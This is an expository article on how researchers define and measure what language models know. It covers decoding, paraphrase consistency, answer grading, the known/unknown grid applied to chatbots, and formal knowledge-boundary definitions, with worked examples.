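# Known and unknown questions for language models: taxonomies, definitions and measurements

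## What is being sorted: facts, questions and answers

A large language model answers some factual questions correctly every time, some only when they are worded a certain way, and some never, even though any encyclopedia has the answer. There are also questions that nobody can answer. Researchers have proposed several schemes for sorting questions along these lines, under names such as "known and unknown questions" or "knowledge boundaries", and these schemes often classify the same fact differently.

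The sorting helps developers who want a model to reply "I don't know" at the right moments, because they first have to find out what the model does not know. It also helps separate wrong answers that have different causes. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) object that standard tests of factual accuracy treat all errors alike, which hides whether the model lacks the fact or has stored it and fails to recall it. A remedy for one problem may do little for the other.

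### From a prompt to an answer

Strictly speaking, as Shanahan (2024) explains in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, a language model is a mathematical function. It takes a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks, and estimates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. Developers train the model by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers used to compute these probabilities, to fit a very large body of text.

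A surrounding program uses the function to produce an answer one token at a time. The program feeds the function the user's text (the prompt), picks one token based on the probabilities, adds that token to the end of the text and runs the function again on the longer text. The program repeats this until it picks a token that marks the end of the answer. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the probability of its first token given the question, times the probability of its second token given the question and the first token, and so on.

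Under greedy decoding, the program always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt in principle always gets the same answer. Under temperature sampling, it draws a token at random, so the same prompt can get many different answers. The temperature setting controls how evenly the probability is spread across the tokens. The program raises each token's probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. For example, if three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the program draws them at those rates at a temperature of 1. The rates flatten to about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at a temperature of 2, and sharpen to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

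*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) asked several small models which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Google's Gemma 2 9B gave the answer "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and the answer "Volvo" a probability of 0.012. With these probabilities, greedy decoding yields "BMW", while sampling at a temperature of 1 yields "BMW" about three times in four and "Volvo" about once in eighty draws. Someone who asks once will probably conclude that the model does not know the answer, even though several hundred samples would almost certainly include a correct one.

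Greedy decoding chooses one token at a time, so it may not produce the answer to which the model assigns the highest total probability. When Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers per question and kept the one with the highest total probability, average accuracy across three models was 22.3 per cent, compared with 21.2 per cent for greedy decoding. The gap is small, but it means that the answer a user sees depends partly on how it was selected.

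### Facts, questions and consistency

A fact here is a proposition such as "Paris is the capital of France". Datasets often store it as a triplet of subject, relation and object (France, capital, Paris). Many questions test the same triplet ("What is the capital of France?", "Which city is the capital of France?"), and several strings count as correct answers to each ("Paris", "the city of Paris"). Gekhman and colleagues account for this in their definition of knowledge by averaging over all the paraphrases of a question. But in their experiments they used one wording per fact, because generating and grading 1,000 answers for each already took a lot of computation. Most tests also use one wording per fact.

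Rewording a question can change a language model's answer. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) tested for this in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, using 328 paraphrases covering 38 relations. They called a model consistent if its behaviour stays the same when the wording changes and the meaning does not, and every model they tried did poorly. *Can Large Language Models Provide Security & Privacy Advice?* (2023) reported a similar problem in Bard and ChatGPT. The chatbots were given 122 common misconceptions in several wordings each, and for about 45 per cent of the misconceptions the responses did not all take the same stance.

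Developers have since replaced those models, so the percentages should not be applied to current ones. Researchers still study the difficulty, however. *Know2Guess* (2026), a benchmark for knowledge boundaries, varies the instructions around each question on models of three sizes and finds that results on individual questions shift in ways that an overall ranking can miss. According to the paper, testing with a single prompt confuses what the model has stored with how well it follows instructions.

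Consistency is also easy to confuse with correctness. The usual measure of consistency is the share of answer pairs that agree across several paraphrases of a question. Five paraphrases make ten pairs, so if four answers match and one differs, six pairs agree and the score is 0.6. This calculation doesn't use the reference answer, the one the dataset counts as correct. *UniArk* (2024), a study of how to extract facts from models, therefore adds a second measure that counts agreement only among correct answers.

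Two small trials show that agreement among a model's answers does not guarantee that they are correct. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts gave three different dates, none in the right season. They then asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. Ten attempts gave only "2" or "3", but the correct number is one. The birthday answers scatter, as one would expect of guesses. The counting answers stay within a narrow range and are wrong every time, so a test that measured only agreement would rate them far too highly. Agreement is still easier to measure than correctness because it doesn't require an answer key.

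### Closed-book questions and their grading

Measuring correctness requires an answer key and some control over where the answer came from. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) gave models questions without any document or search tool, a task they called closed-book question answering. A model that answers correctly must have used knowledge stored in its weights (parametric knowledge) or guessed well. Guessing is a real possibility for some relations. Gekhman and colleagues tested spouses but not capital cities, because there are only about 200 capitals in the world but billions of people whom a given person might have married.

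The oldest way to grade the answers is exact match. A script converts the model's answer and the reference answer to lower case, removes articles, punctuation and extra spaces, and checks whether the two strings are identical. This is easy to run and repeat, but it rejects many correct answers. Roberts and colleagues read 150 answers that exact match had rejected and judged only 62 per cent of them to be wrong. Twenty differed from the reference only in phrasing. For example, the dataset named the actress in a television series as "Kate Mulgrew", and the model gave her full name, Katherine Kiernan Maria Mulgrew. Another twenty were correct answers that the dataset did not list. For the place from which the United States launches space shuttles, the dataset had "Florida", and the model gave a launch pad at the Kennedy Space Center. The remaining seventeen questions had no definite answer without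 further context, such as the date of asking. After correcting for these cases, Roberts and colleagues put the model's accuracy at 57.8 per cent, whereas their best model had scored 35.2 per cent on that dataset by exact match.

Many researchers now use a second language model as the judge. It receives the question, the reference answer and the candidate answer, and returns a grade. SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark described in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), has three grades: correct, incorrect and not attempted. Its creators wrote each question to have a single indisputable answer, which makes grading easier. The separate grade for not attempting matters because, under plain right-or-wrong grading, a guess can only gain points, while admitting ignorance always earns zero. Kalai and colleagues argue that this scoring teaches models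 to guess.

Judges recognise far more correct answers than exact match does. In a comparison by Gekhman and colleagues, exact match caught between 19 and 40 per cent of the correct answers, depending on the relation. They report that the judge caught all of them but also accepted a few wrong answers. The judge may still have missed some correct ones. For questions about spouses, it rejected 311,324 answers, and a check of 135 of those by hand found no mistakes. A sample of that size could easily miss an error rate of one per cent, which would amount to some 3,100 missed answers, almost as many as the roughly 3,400 correct ones they counted for that relation. A smaller check in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) found its judge 92 per cent accurate on short answers and 94 per cent on long ones. Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026),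 in *How Correct Is Your Answer?*, add that judges are expensive, that their verdicts depend on the wording of their instructions, and that they have biases, such as one related to answer length.

Even a perfect judge would have trouble deciding how detailed an answer must be. *How to Evaluate your Question Answering System Every Day*, an early paper on grading, notes that George Washington was born in Virginia, in the United States and on Earth, and that only one of these is much use as an answer. In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) show how this affects measurements of knowledge. The Guildhall School of Music and Drama is headquartered at the Barbican Centre, in London. If the dataset lists only "Barbican Centre", the true answer "London" counts as an error. They also asked ChatGPT when a man named Mark Bils was born and got 22 March 1958, 19 May 1958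 and 15 August 1958. All three dates are wrong but have the right year. A grader who requires the full date will score the model as having no knowledge of the birth date, although it has very probably learned the year.

Yona and colleagues address this by listing reference answers from fine to coarse and scoring separately whether an answer matches any level and how informative that level is. The new scoring alone changes little, because models under ordinary decoding tend to give specific answers even when the specifics are wrong. But when the researchers sampled several answers and had a model state what the answers had in common (for example, "1958"), accuracy rose by nearly 20 percentage points on average. Some apparent gaps in knowledge were therefore questions the models could answer correctly, but less specifically.

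Most benchmarks leave the matter to the judge's instructions. *Cortex* (2026) counts an "incomplete" answer as incorrect and one that is "too vague" to make a factual claim as not attempted, so "London" could receive either grade. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) counts a wrong statement as incorrect even if the model hedges it, and counts a question as not attempted whenever the judge fails to return a usable grade. Yotkova and colleagues would replace the few grades with eight, which separate, among other things, a partial answer from a contradictory one, and a correct answer with true additions from a correct answer with false ones. These grades describe an answer better, but researchers must still decide which of them count as knowing.

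### One fact in three wordings

Take the fact that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and suppose a model responds to three wordings as follows. The answers are invented.

| Wording | Answer | Exact match with "Canberra" | Judge that accepts coarser answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra | correct | correct |
| Which city is Australia's capital? | Sydney | incorrect | incorrect |
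| Where is Australia's national capital? | In the Australian Capital Territory | incorrect | correct |

Whether this model counts as knowing the capital of Australia depends on how it is tested and scored. It does if the dataset contains only the wording in the top row, but not if it contains only the wording in the middle row. When all the wordings are included, the model passes if one success is enough and fails if every wording must succeed. A majority rule gives opposite verdicts under exact match and the lenient judge. Under temperature sampling, the middle wording might produce "Canberra" in four draws out of ten, and somebody would have to decide whether four is enough.

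Each rule in the table is a defensible reading of "know", so more careful testing would not remove the differences between them. Each rule also has a drawback. If one correct answer is enough, a model that guesses among 200 capitals will eventually name the right one, given enough wordings and draws. A rule that requires success on every wording can classify a fact as unknown because of one clumsy question, even if the model answers all the others correctly. A scheme therefore has to define who the knower is and what counts as evidence of knowing before it can sort anything.

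A claim that a language model knows something could be about any of several things, such as the bare model (a function from tokens to probabilities), the chatbot that a developer has built around it, or a larger system that can also search the web. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Shanahan denied that the bare model really knows anything. He argued that it may give "Burundi" a high probability as the next word after a phrase about the country south of Rwanda without knowing where Burundi is. He has since explained that he meant this as a point about the proper use of words. He now finds it reasonable to say that the bare model encodes knowledge, but misleading to say that it has beliefs. He thinks talk of belief needs fewer caveats as the system gains ways to look things up and act. Which of these is meant also affects measurement, because a correct answer from a chatbot that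 has just read a web page is poor evidence of what the model's weights encode.

Researchers use very different evidence to decide whether a model knows a fact. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models*, consider a fixed question or a handful of paraphrases unreliable, and search for the prompt that works best for each fact. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, draws one boundary around the facts a model gets right in every tested wording and another around those it gets right in at least one. *BeHonest* (2024) describes finding the exact boundary as a significant challenge and approximates it by repeated sampling. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, require correct answers to two wordings of each question, which eight small models gave for between 1.5 and 20.9 per cent of 1,500 questions.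 They call what they measure "factual accessibility" and define it relative to a particular question, conversation history, way of running the model and grading rule. They hold that any claim about what the model represents internally needs separate evidence.

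## The four-way grid of known and unknown

The best-known scheme for sorting questions has four cells: known knowns, known unknowns, unknown knowns and unknown unknowns. A question's cell depends on whether someone knows the answer and whether they realise that they do or don't. Several research groups have applied this grid to language models, but they use the four labels to mean different things.

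### From group training to the Pentagon

The idea is much older than language models. A medieval Arabic epigram, which the theologian al-Ghazali credited to al-Khalil ibn Ahmad, divides people into four kinds by whether they know and whether they know that they know. It also gives a treatment for each kind. For example, someone who doesn't realise that they know is asleep and needs waking, and someone who realises that they don't know needs teaching.

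In 1955 the American psychologists Joseph Luft and Harrington Ingham drew a similar grid for work with groups, and named it the Johari window after their first names. It compares what a person knows about themselves with what the people around them know about that person. The open cell holds what both know, the blind cell what only the others know, the hidden cell what only the person knows, and the unknown cell what neither knows. Luft's definitions, repeated in Bergquist's *The New Johari Window #2*, concern behaviour, feelings and motivation rather than answers to questions. Deciding what belongs in each cell proved difficult. Newstrom and Rubenfeld, in *The Johari Window* (1983), judged that the few attempts to put the model into operation had been relatively unsuccessful.

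Engineers and officers in American defence procurement were talking about "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns" by the late 1960s. The phrases became famous on 12 February 2002, when Donald Rumsfeld, then U.S. Secretary of Defense, answered a question about the lack of evidence that Iraq was supplying terrorists with weapons of mass destruction (U.S. Department of Defense, *DoD News Briefing*, 2002). He listed known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns, but not the fourth combination, "unknown knowns". The philosopher Slavoj Žižek added it in *What Donald Rumsfeld Doesn't Know That He Knows About Torture* (2004), using it to mean beliefs and practices that people pretend not to know about, although these shape their public values.

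In Errol Morris's documentary *The Unknown Known* (2013), Rumsfeld explained the term in two incompatible ways. He first said it meant things you think you know but turn out not to, and later said it meant things you know without knowing that you do. Only the later explanation fits the grid, because something you wrongly think you know is an unknown unknown.

### Two axes

The second word of each label is "known" if the knower has the answer to the question and "unknown" if it doesn't. The first word describes awareness, which here means correctly judging whether one has the answer. The examples below are replies from an invented chatbot.

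| | Has the answer | Lacks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Judges this correctly** | Known known. "What is the capital of France?" It answers "Paris" and stands by it. | Known unknown. "What is my dentist's name?" It replies that it has no way of knowing. |
| **Misjudges this** | Unknown known. "What is the capital of Burkina Faso?" It claims not to know, but names Ouagadougou every time it is told to guess. | Unknown unknown. "When did my village school open?" It states a wrong year as fact. |

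Awareness is easy to confuse with a belief that one has the answer. The two amount to the same thing when the chatbot can answer the question, but they are opposites when it can't, because a chatbot that believes it knows when the school opened is unaware of its ignorance. This difficulty arises in the caption to the grid in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024). The caption explains "known" as what the model believes it knows, which would make a confident error a known unknown, but the cells themselves follow the usual reading.

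The grid also covers less for language models than for defence planning. Rumsfeld's unknown unknowns included threats that nobody had thought of, so nobody could ask about them. A test states every question, so the model can misjudge only whether it knows the answer.

### Three versions for language models

The grid in *Knowledge of Knowledge* (Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues, 2023) is the closest to Rumsfeld's. Its axes are awareness and understanding, and its examples concern what people in general know. The boiling temperature of water is a known known, and the number of planets in the universe is a known unknown. How gravity works was an unknown unknown until its discovery. The unknown known is how to tell the stomach to digest, which people's bodies do without their attention. This is a skill rather than a fact, and it is hard to see what question would test a model for something similar.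 The experiments focus on known unknowns, which the paper defines as questions with no definitive answer, such as what existed before the Big Bang. They compare these with questions that have answers.

Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, put the model's memory on one axis and its ability to comprehend and use knowledge on the other. An unknown known is then something the model has in memory but fails to apply. To turn more of these into known knowns, they suggest techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Such techniques address poor performance and have little to do with self-awareness. For information the model lacks, however, the second axis does represent self-awareness, since they treat the ratio of known unknowns to unknown unknowns as a sign of how well a model understands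 its own limits. The axis therefore stands for two different abilities, and their main test covers only self-awareness, by checking whether models express uncertainty about questions that have no answer.

Cheng and colleagues use a model's behaviour to sort questions into all four cells. They sampled ten answers to each of a large set of trivia questions from Llama-2-7b-chat, a small Meta chatbot, and labelled a question "known" only if all ten were correct. They then trained the model to give one of its own correct answers to the known questions and a fixed refusal sentence to the rest. They tested the trained model with greedy decoding on 11,313 further questions, labelled in the same way using the original model's answers. They counted a reply as correct if it contained the reference answer, and as a refusal if it contained the fixed sentence.

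| Reply in the test | Label from the ten earlier answers | Cell | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | not used | known known | 28.57% |
| Refusal | known | unknown known | 19.24% |
| Refusal | unknown | known unknown | 46.19% |
| Wrong answer | not used | unknown unknown | 6.00% |

An advantage of these rules is that anyone can apply them without looking inside the model. They also use two different tests of whether the model has the answer. If the model refuses, the test is based on its ten earlier answers, but if it replies, only the new reply counts.

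### Whose knowledge the cells describe

The same question can belong in different cells for different people or models. Whether intelligent life exists elsewhere in the universe is a known unknown for humanity, but an unknown unknown for a model that flatly answers "yes". Kalai's birthday is a known known for Kalai but was an unknown unknown for DeepSeek-V3, which guessed it wrong.

Confusing what people know with what a model knows can distort a measurement. Yin and colleagues used questions whose answers are in Wikipedia as their answerable set, reasoning that models learn from Wikipedia and so plausibly have the knowledge they need. But GPT-4, which they tested on a random sample of 100 questions, got only 42.64 per cent of the answerable ones right. They scored models with F1, which combines the share of questions drawing an expression of uncertainty that were really unanswerable with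 the share of unanswerable questions that drew one. Expressing uncertainty about an answerable question therefore lowers a model's score, even if the model doesn't know the answer.

Suppose a model is as accurate as GPT-4 and expresses uncertainty on exactly the questions it can't answer. The full dataset has 1,032 unanswerable and 2,337 answerable questions. The model would express uncertainty on all 1,032 unanswerable questions and on about 1,340 answerable ones, which the scoring would treat as mistakes. Its F1 would be about 61 per cent, whereas GPT-4 scored 75.47 per cent and two human volunteers averaged 84.93. The measure therefore rewards a model for recognising questions that nobody can answer, but it can penalise the model for recognising questions that others can answer and it can't. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) accordingly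 separates tests that use the same known and unknown questions for every model from tests that label questions as known or unknown for each model.

The unknown unknowns cell depends on what the evaluator knows, because a wrong answer can be placed there only by comparing it with a reference answer. In the Johari window this would be the blind cell, which holds what other people can see about a person but the person can't. If the evaluator's list of answers is incomplete, some correct replies are also placed in this cell, and the model is counted as unaware of its ignorance when it actually gave a right answer. Cheng and colleagues cite a finding that their matching method agrees with human graders about 90 per cent of the time on this kind of trivia. An error rate near 10 per cent could make a large difference to a cell that holds only 6 per cent of the questions.

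### Hard cases

Cheng and colleagues count any correct answer as a known known, and their figures show that this includes answers the model didn't reliably know. The original model knew 45.05 per cent of the test questions, meaning that it answered them correctly in all ten draws. Refusals of known questions made up 19.24 points of that, leaving at most 25.81 points for correct answers to known questions. Yet known knowns came to 28.57 per cent, so at least 2.76 per cent of the questions, or about 310, were counted as known knowns despite being labelled "unknown". Some of these answers were probably guesses. For others, the model may have known the answer but missed it once or twice in ten draws, and a single correct reply isn't enough to distinguish the two cases.

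Suppose the chatbot hedges a correct answer by replying, "I'm not certain, but I think it's Ouagadougou." Cheng and colleagues would count this as a known known, because the reply contains the reference answer and lacks the refusal sentence. Yin and colleagues look for passages that resemble a list of uncertain sentences, so they would probably record that the model had treated an answerable question as unanswerable. Neither method treats the hedge as a report of mild doubt. If the model gets this capital right six times in ten, that report is accurate, but the grid has no cell for it.

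**Policy refusals.** Developers train chatbots to decline some questions that they could answer, such as how to make poisons. Such a refusal doesn't show whether the model has the answer or thinks it has. The behavioural rules would misclassify it in a way that depends on its wording. If the chatbot declined in all ten earlier draws, the question would be labelled "unknown". A later refusal in the fixed sentence would then count as an honest admission of ignorance, whereas "I can't help with that" would count as a wrong answer and so as an unknown unknown. Trivia questions seldom raise this problem, but wording caused trouble even there. On a set of questions about made-up entities, one of the trained models sometimes rephrased the refusal sentence, so Cheng and colleagues had to search for just part of it. The Johari window handles policy refusals better, because its hidden cell is for things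 that a person knows and keeps from others.

**Partial knowledge.** For ChatGPT, "When was Mark Bils born?" is an unknown unknown, and "In what year was Mark Bils born?" is very probably a known known. The grid can represent this difference if its cells hold questions rather than topics. It works less well for questions with several parts. A model that names four of Switzerland's five neighbours has most of the answer, but a yes-or-no rule has to count the question as known, which ignores the missing country, or as unknown, which ignores the four it named.

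### Matters of degree

The grid splits possession and awareness into two categories each, but both come in degrees, as the hedge and the list of neighbours suggest. A ten-out-of-ten standard puts a question that the model gets right nine times in the same category as one it never gets right. Labels near the threshold can also change from one run to the next. If the true chance of a correct answer is 90 per cent, the model has only about a 35 per cent chance of giving ten correct answers in a row, so the procedure would label the question "unknown" about two times in three.

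The position of the cut also affects a model's score. Cheng and colleagues add the known knowns and known unknowns together and call the total the "truthful" rate. They report that this rate rises as they demand more correct draws, and infer that a strict standard helps the model tell what it knows from what it doesn't. But part of the rise may occur because a stricter standard labels more questions "unknown", which makes refusals correct more often. On Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google searches, the strict standard labelled 75.35 per cent of the questions "unknown", so a model that refused everything would have outscored the best of their trained models, which scored 72.30 per cent. On the original trivia questions, however, the best method scored 78.96 per cent, while refusing everything would have scored 54.95.

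Defenders of the grid can reply that it separates ignorance from unawareness of ignorance, and that the two need different remedies. More training data or a document to read can supply a missing fact, but a model that doesn't notice the gap needs to learn to decline, which will not teach it the fact. The results of Cheng and colleagues support this. When they only instructed the model to admit ignorance, 37.36 per cent of the trivia questions were known knowns and 29.58 per cent known unknowns. After the training described above, known unknowns rose to 46.19 per cent, but known knowns fell to 28.57 per cent because the model had also begun to refuse questions it could answer. Further training on pairs of better and worse replies raised known knowns to 39.30 per cent, while known unknowns fell to 38.59 per cent. A test that counted only correct answers would have shown the loss from the first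 round of training but not the gain. Amayuelas and colleagues found a milder version of this trade-off, with training that made models better at expressing uncertainty but slightly less accurate on ordinary questions.

The reply is a good argument for keeping two axes, but each axis can have more than two values. Researchers can record how often a model answers a question correctly and how confident it is, then sort the results into categories if they need to. They still have to compare the two measurements question by question. Li and colleagues describe calibration, the usual standard for graded confidence, as a match between stated confidence and actual accuracy, so that answers given with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time. A model that gets 40 per cent of all questions right and reports 40 per cent confidence in every answer meets this standard perfectly, but its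 confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to trust.

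## Formal boundaries: what some prompt, or every prompt, can draw out

The grid assumes that a model either has an answer or doesn't, so it has no place for a model that answers one wording of a question and fails on another. Jiang (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, described this problem using sentences for a model to complete. A model that fails on "Obama is a _ by profession" may succeed on "Obama worked as a _", so testing with any single prompt gives only a lower bound on what the model knows. Better prompts raise this bound, and in Jiang's experiments accuracy rose from 31.1 to 39.6 per cent. Later researchers built formal definitions on this idea, sorting facts by whether every wording, some wording or no wording draws out the answer.

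### Three types of knowledge

Yin and colleagues, whose 2024 paper comes from a different group than the 2023 study of self-awareness, start from a fact, all the questions that could test it, and all the acceptable answers. Let p(q, a) be the probability that a model gives to answer a when asked question q. They choose a threshold, ε, which must be greater than 0.5, and define three types:

- Prompt-agnostic knowledge: p(q, a) > ε for every question and answer.
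- Unanswerable knowledge: p(q, a) < ε for every question and answer.
- Prompt-sensitive knowledge: everything else.

The knowledge boundary includes both prompt-agnostic and prompt-sensitive facts, so a fact falls within it if at least one wording of the prompt succeeds. "Unanswerable" means only that the model in question can't answer.

With a threshold above 0.5, the correct answer must be more probable than all other answers combined. This is stricter than greedy decoding, which can produce a correct answer with a probability of 0.3 if every alternative is less likely. The definition also fails when a question has two acceptable answers. "Paris" and "the city of Paris" can't both have a probability above 0.5, so under a literal reading this fact could never count as prompt-agnostic. If a model gave each of them 0.45 under every wording, it would be right nine times in ten, and the fact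 would still count as unanswerable. In their experiments, Yin and colleagues avoid this by accepting any correct answer.

### Searching for a prompt that works

Nobody can try every wording, so Yin and colleagues search for the prompt that makes the correct answer most probable. They want a method that works on most models and finds as much prompt-sensitive knowledge as possible. It must keep the subject and relation of the original question, and it should usually fail to draw out the answer when the model lacks the fact.

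Their method relies on the way a model represents text. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A program can't change a word slightly, but it can change an embedding slightly and calculate whether the correct answer becomes more probable. The search goes as follows:

1. Convert the original question into embeddings.
2. Run the model and calculate a penalty, Φ = L + λ₁R + λ₂δ. L is high when the correct answer is improbable. R is the distance between the model's internal representations of the current prompt and the original question. δ is the distance between the prompt's embeddings and those of real tokens. The two λs set how much R and δ count.
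3. Change the embeddings slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty.
4. If an embedding is now close enough to that of a real token, replace it with that token's embedding.
5. Repeat for up to 25 rounds.

When a fact has several wordings, the search runs separately from each one. The program needs the model's weights to calculate the changes, so it can't search a model that a company offers only through an online interface.

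On ParaRel, the set of paraphrases by Elazar and colleagues, one randomly chosen wording drew out 34.43 per cent of the facts from Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model. Trying all the paraphrases and counting a fact if any of them succeeded raised this to 54.78 per cent, and the method's search raised it to 71.36 per cent. For GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, the three figures were 9.27, 18.18 and 47.68 per cent. For Vicuna, a chatbot based on Llama, trying all the paraphrases with a few solved examples in the prompt did as well as the search.

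### Three boundaries and four types

*Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2025) objects that the grid lacks a formal definition and that Yin and colleagues consider only the limits of a particular model. It proposes three boundaries, each inside the next. The outward boundary contains the facts a model gets right in every wording tested. The parametric boundary contains the facts that at least one possible wording can draw out of it, and the universal boundary contains everything humans know and can express as questions and answers.

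These boundaries separate four types of knowledge. In the formulas below, Q is the set of all question-and-answer pairs that express a fact, and T is the part of Q that researchers have tested. The symbol ∀ means "for every", and ∃ means "there is at least one".

| Type | Position | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-agnostic known | Inside the outward boundary | ∀ (q, a) in T: p(q, a) > ε |
| Prompt-sensitive known | Between outward and parametric | ∃ (q, a) in Q: p(q, a) > ε, and ∃ (q, a) in T: p(q, a) < ε |
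| Model-specific unknown | Between parametric and universal | ∀ (q, a) in Q: p(q, a) < ε |
| Model-agnostic unknown | Outside the universal boundary | Q is empty |

Yin and colleagues call a fact prompt-agnostic only if the model answers correctly under every possible wording of the question, whereas the survey requires correct answers only under the wordings tested. The survey's condition can be checked, but the result depends on which wordings the researchers chose. The survey also separates facts that a particular model lacks from facts that nobody knows, while Yin and colleagues class both as unanswerable.

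The formula for the parametric boundary covers only what some question can draw out of the model. The model's weights might also store facts that no question can draw out, so the boundary may be narrower than the name "parametric" suggests.

### One fact and five prompts

Suppose a researcher tests whether a model knows that Spain and Portugal signed the Treaty of Tordesillas in 1494. The threshold is 0.5, and the probabilities are invented.

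| Prompt | Probability of "1494" |
|---|---|
| When was the Treaty of Tordesillas signed? | 0.42 |
| In what year did Spain and Portugal sign the Treaty of Tordesillas? | 0.47 |
| What is the date of the Treaty of Tordesillas? | 0.18 |
| Which year saw the signing of the Treaty of Tordesillas? | 0.38 |
| The Treaty of Tordesillas, signed in | 0.71 |

After four prompts, the fact looks like a model-specific unknown, because every probability is below 0.5. The fifth prompt makes it prompt-sensitive, although neither the model nor the fact has changed. A threshold of 0.45 would also have changed the classification, because the second prompt would have succeeded. Although the second prompt fails at 0.5, a user who typed it would probably have received the correct answer under greedy decoding, because "1494" was probably the most likely answer.

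A fifth prompt can also move a fact from prompt-agnostic to prompt-sensitive, as it would if the first four probabilities had all been above 0.5 and the fifth had been 0.3. Further prompts can never move it back, because a fact is prompt-sensitive once it has one success and one failure. The prompt-sensitive group therefore tends to grow as researchers try more wordings, and its size is hard to compare between two studies unless they used similar numbers of prompts.

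### What testing can confirm

Prompt-sensitive knowledge is also the only one of Yin and colleagues' three types that testing can confirm. One success and one failure prove it, but no number of tests can prove that every possible wording works or that none does. The survey avoids this problem for prompt-agnostic facts by limiting the condition to tested wordings. For model-specific unknowns, it still includes all possible wordings, so a researcher who has seen only failures can't tell whether the model lacks the fact or they haven't found the right prompt.

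Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) accept this limitation in *Probing the Knowledge Boundary*. They ask a model for everything it can produce on a topic, and define its "extractable knowledge frontier" relative to the questioning procedure rather than as a fixed property of the model. They stop when a round adds fewer than three new statements, the collection grows by less than 1 per cent, or less than 10 per cent of the output is new, or after 15 rounds. These cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary, but they make clear what "the model produced nothing more" means.

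Researchers can test whether a model answers a question correctly in some wording, or in every wording, over a stated set of paraphrases. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) do this for 13 models in *Same Question, Different Answers*. They had a language model write the paraphrases, removed those that changed the meaning, and used deterministic decoding so that random sampling couldn't account for the differences. They call the share of questions a model gets right in at least one wording its "maximum capability", and the share it gets right in every wording its "reliable capability". Paraphrasing usually changed average accuracy by no more than about 5 percentage points, but it changed the grade on up to 23 per cent of questions.

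Some of those changes are only between a wrong answer and no answer, because the grades for factual questions include "not attempted". On SimpleQA, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 got 9.1 per cent of the original questions right, and 6.8 per cent when Faghih and colleagues took the most common grade across wordings. The two grades differed for 21.8 per cent of questions. At most 15.9 per cent (9.1 plus 6.8) can have involved a correct answer, so for at least 5.9 per cent the model switched between answering wrongly and not attempting an answer. Rewording a question can therefore change how willing a model is to guess without showing whether it knows the fact.

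### Prompts that supply the answer

A correct answer shows that the model knows the fact only if the prompt didn't help too much. A sixth prompt for the treaty could be, "Two years after Columbus first crossed the Atlantic, Spain and Portugal signed the Treaty of Tordesillas. What year was it?" A model that knows only the date of Columbus's crossing can add two to 1492. The prompt keeps the subject and relation of the original question, but it adds enough information to work out the answer.

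Almost any output meets the "some prompt" condition unless there is some limit on what the prompt can mean. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) looked for short strings of tokens that, when added to a text, would make a chosen token the most likely continuation. For each of the 75 tokens that were initially most likely, strings of ten tokens or fewer did this at least 85 per cent of the time. Strings of four or fewer were enough for some of the least likely tokens.

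A search for prompts can also build the answers into the prompt. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, studied methods that use known facts to tune one prompt for a whole relation, such as a person's occupation, and then test it on other facts. As a control, they replaced a model's trained weights with random numbers. Such a network contains no learned facts, but their own method still found prompts that made it produce some correct answers. Most of these prompts made it give the most common answer in the tuning data. Even with a trained model, one tuned prompt for the relation "position held" produced "bishop" for every person in the test. *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey of this research, described it as still unclear whether the gains from tuned prompts came from answers leaking into the prompts in this way.

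The search by Yin and colleagues could leak the answer into the prompt more directly, because it tunes each prompt to produce one particular answer. They checked for this by searching for prompts that would draw out false statements, such as that Adobe created IBM Connections. Their method succeeded for between 2.81 and 4.82 per cent of these statements, depending on the model. AutoPrompt, an older method that lacks their penalty for changing the prompt's meaning, succeeded for between 33.09 and 92.38 per cent. This suggests that the penalty largely prevents the search from forcing arbitrary answers.

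This check is less informative about hints towards true answers, because a model may be harder to prompt into a false statement that conflicts with what it has learned. For the answer "indigo", the search changed the original prompt "Isatis tinctoria is a source of" to "Isatis tinctoria, a source of the natural dye". Indigo is one of the best-known natural dyes, so a model could complete the new sentence correctly without knowing anything about the plant. Yin and colleagues nevertheless present the change as leaving the model room to reason.

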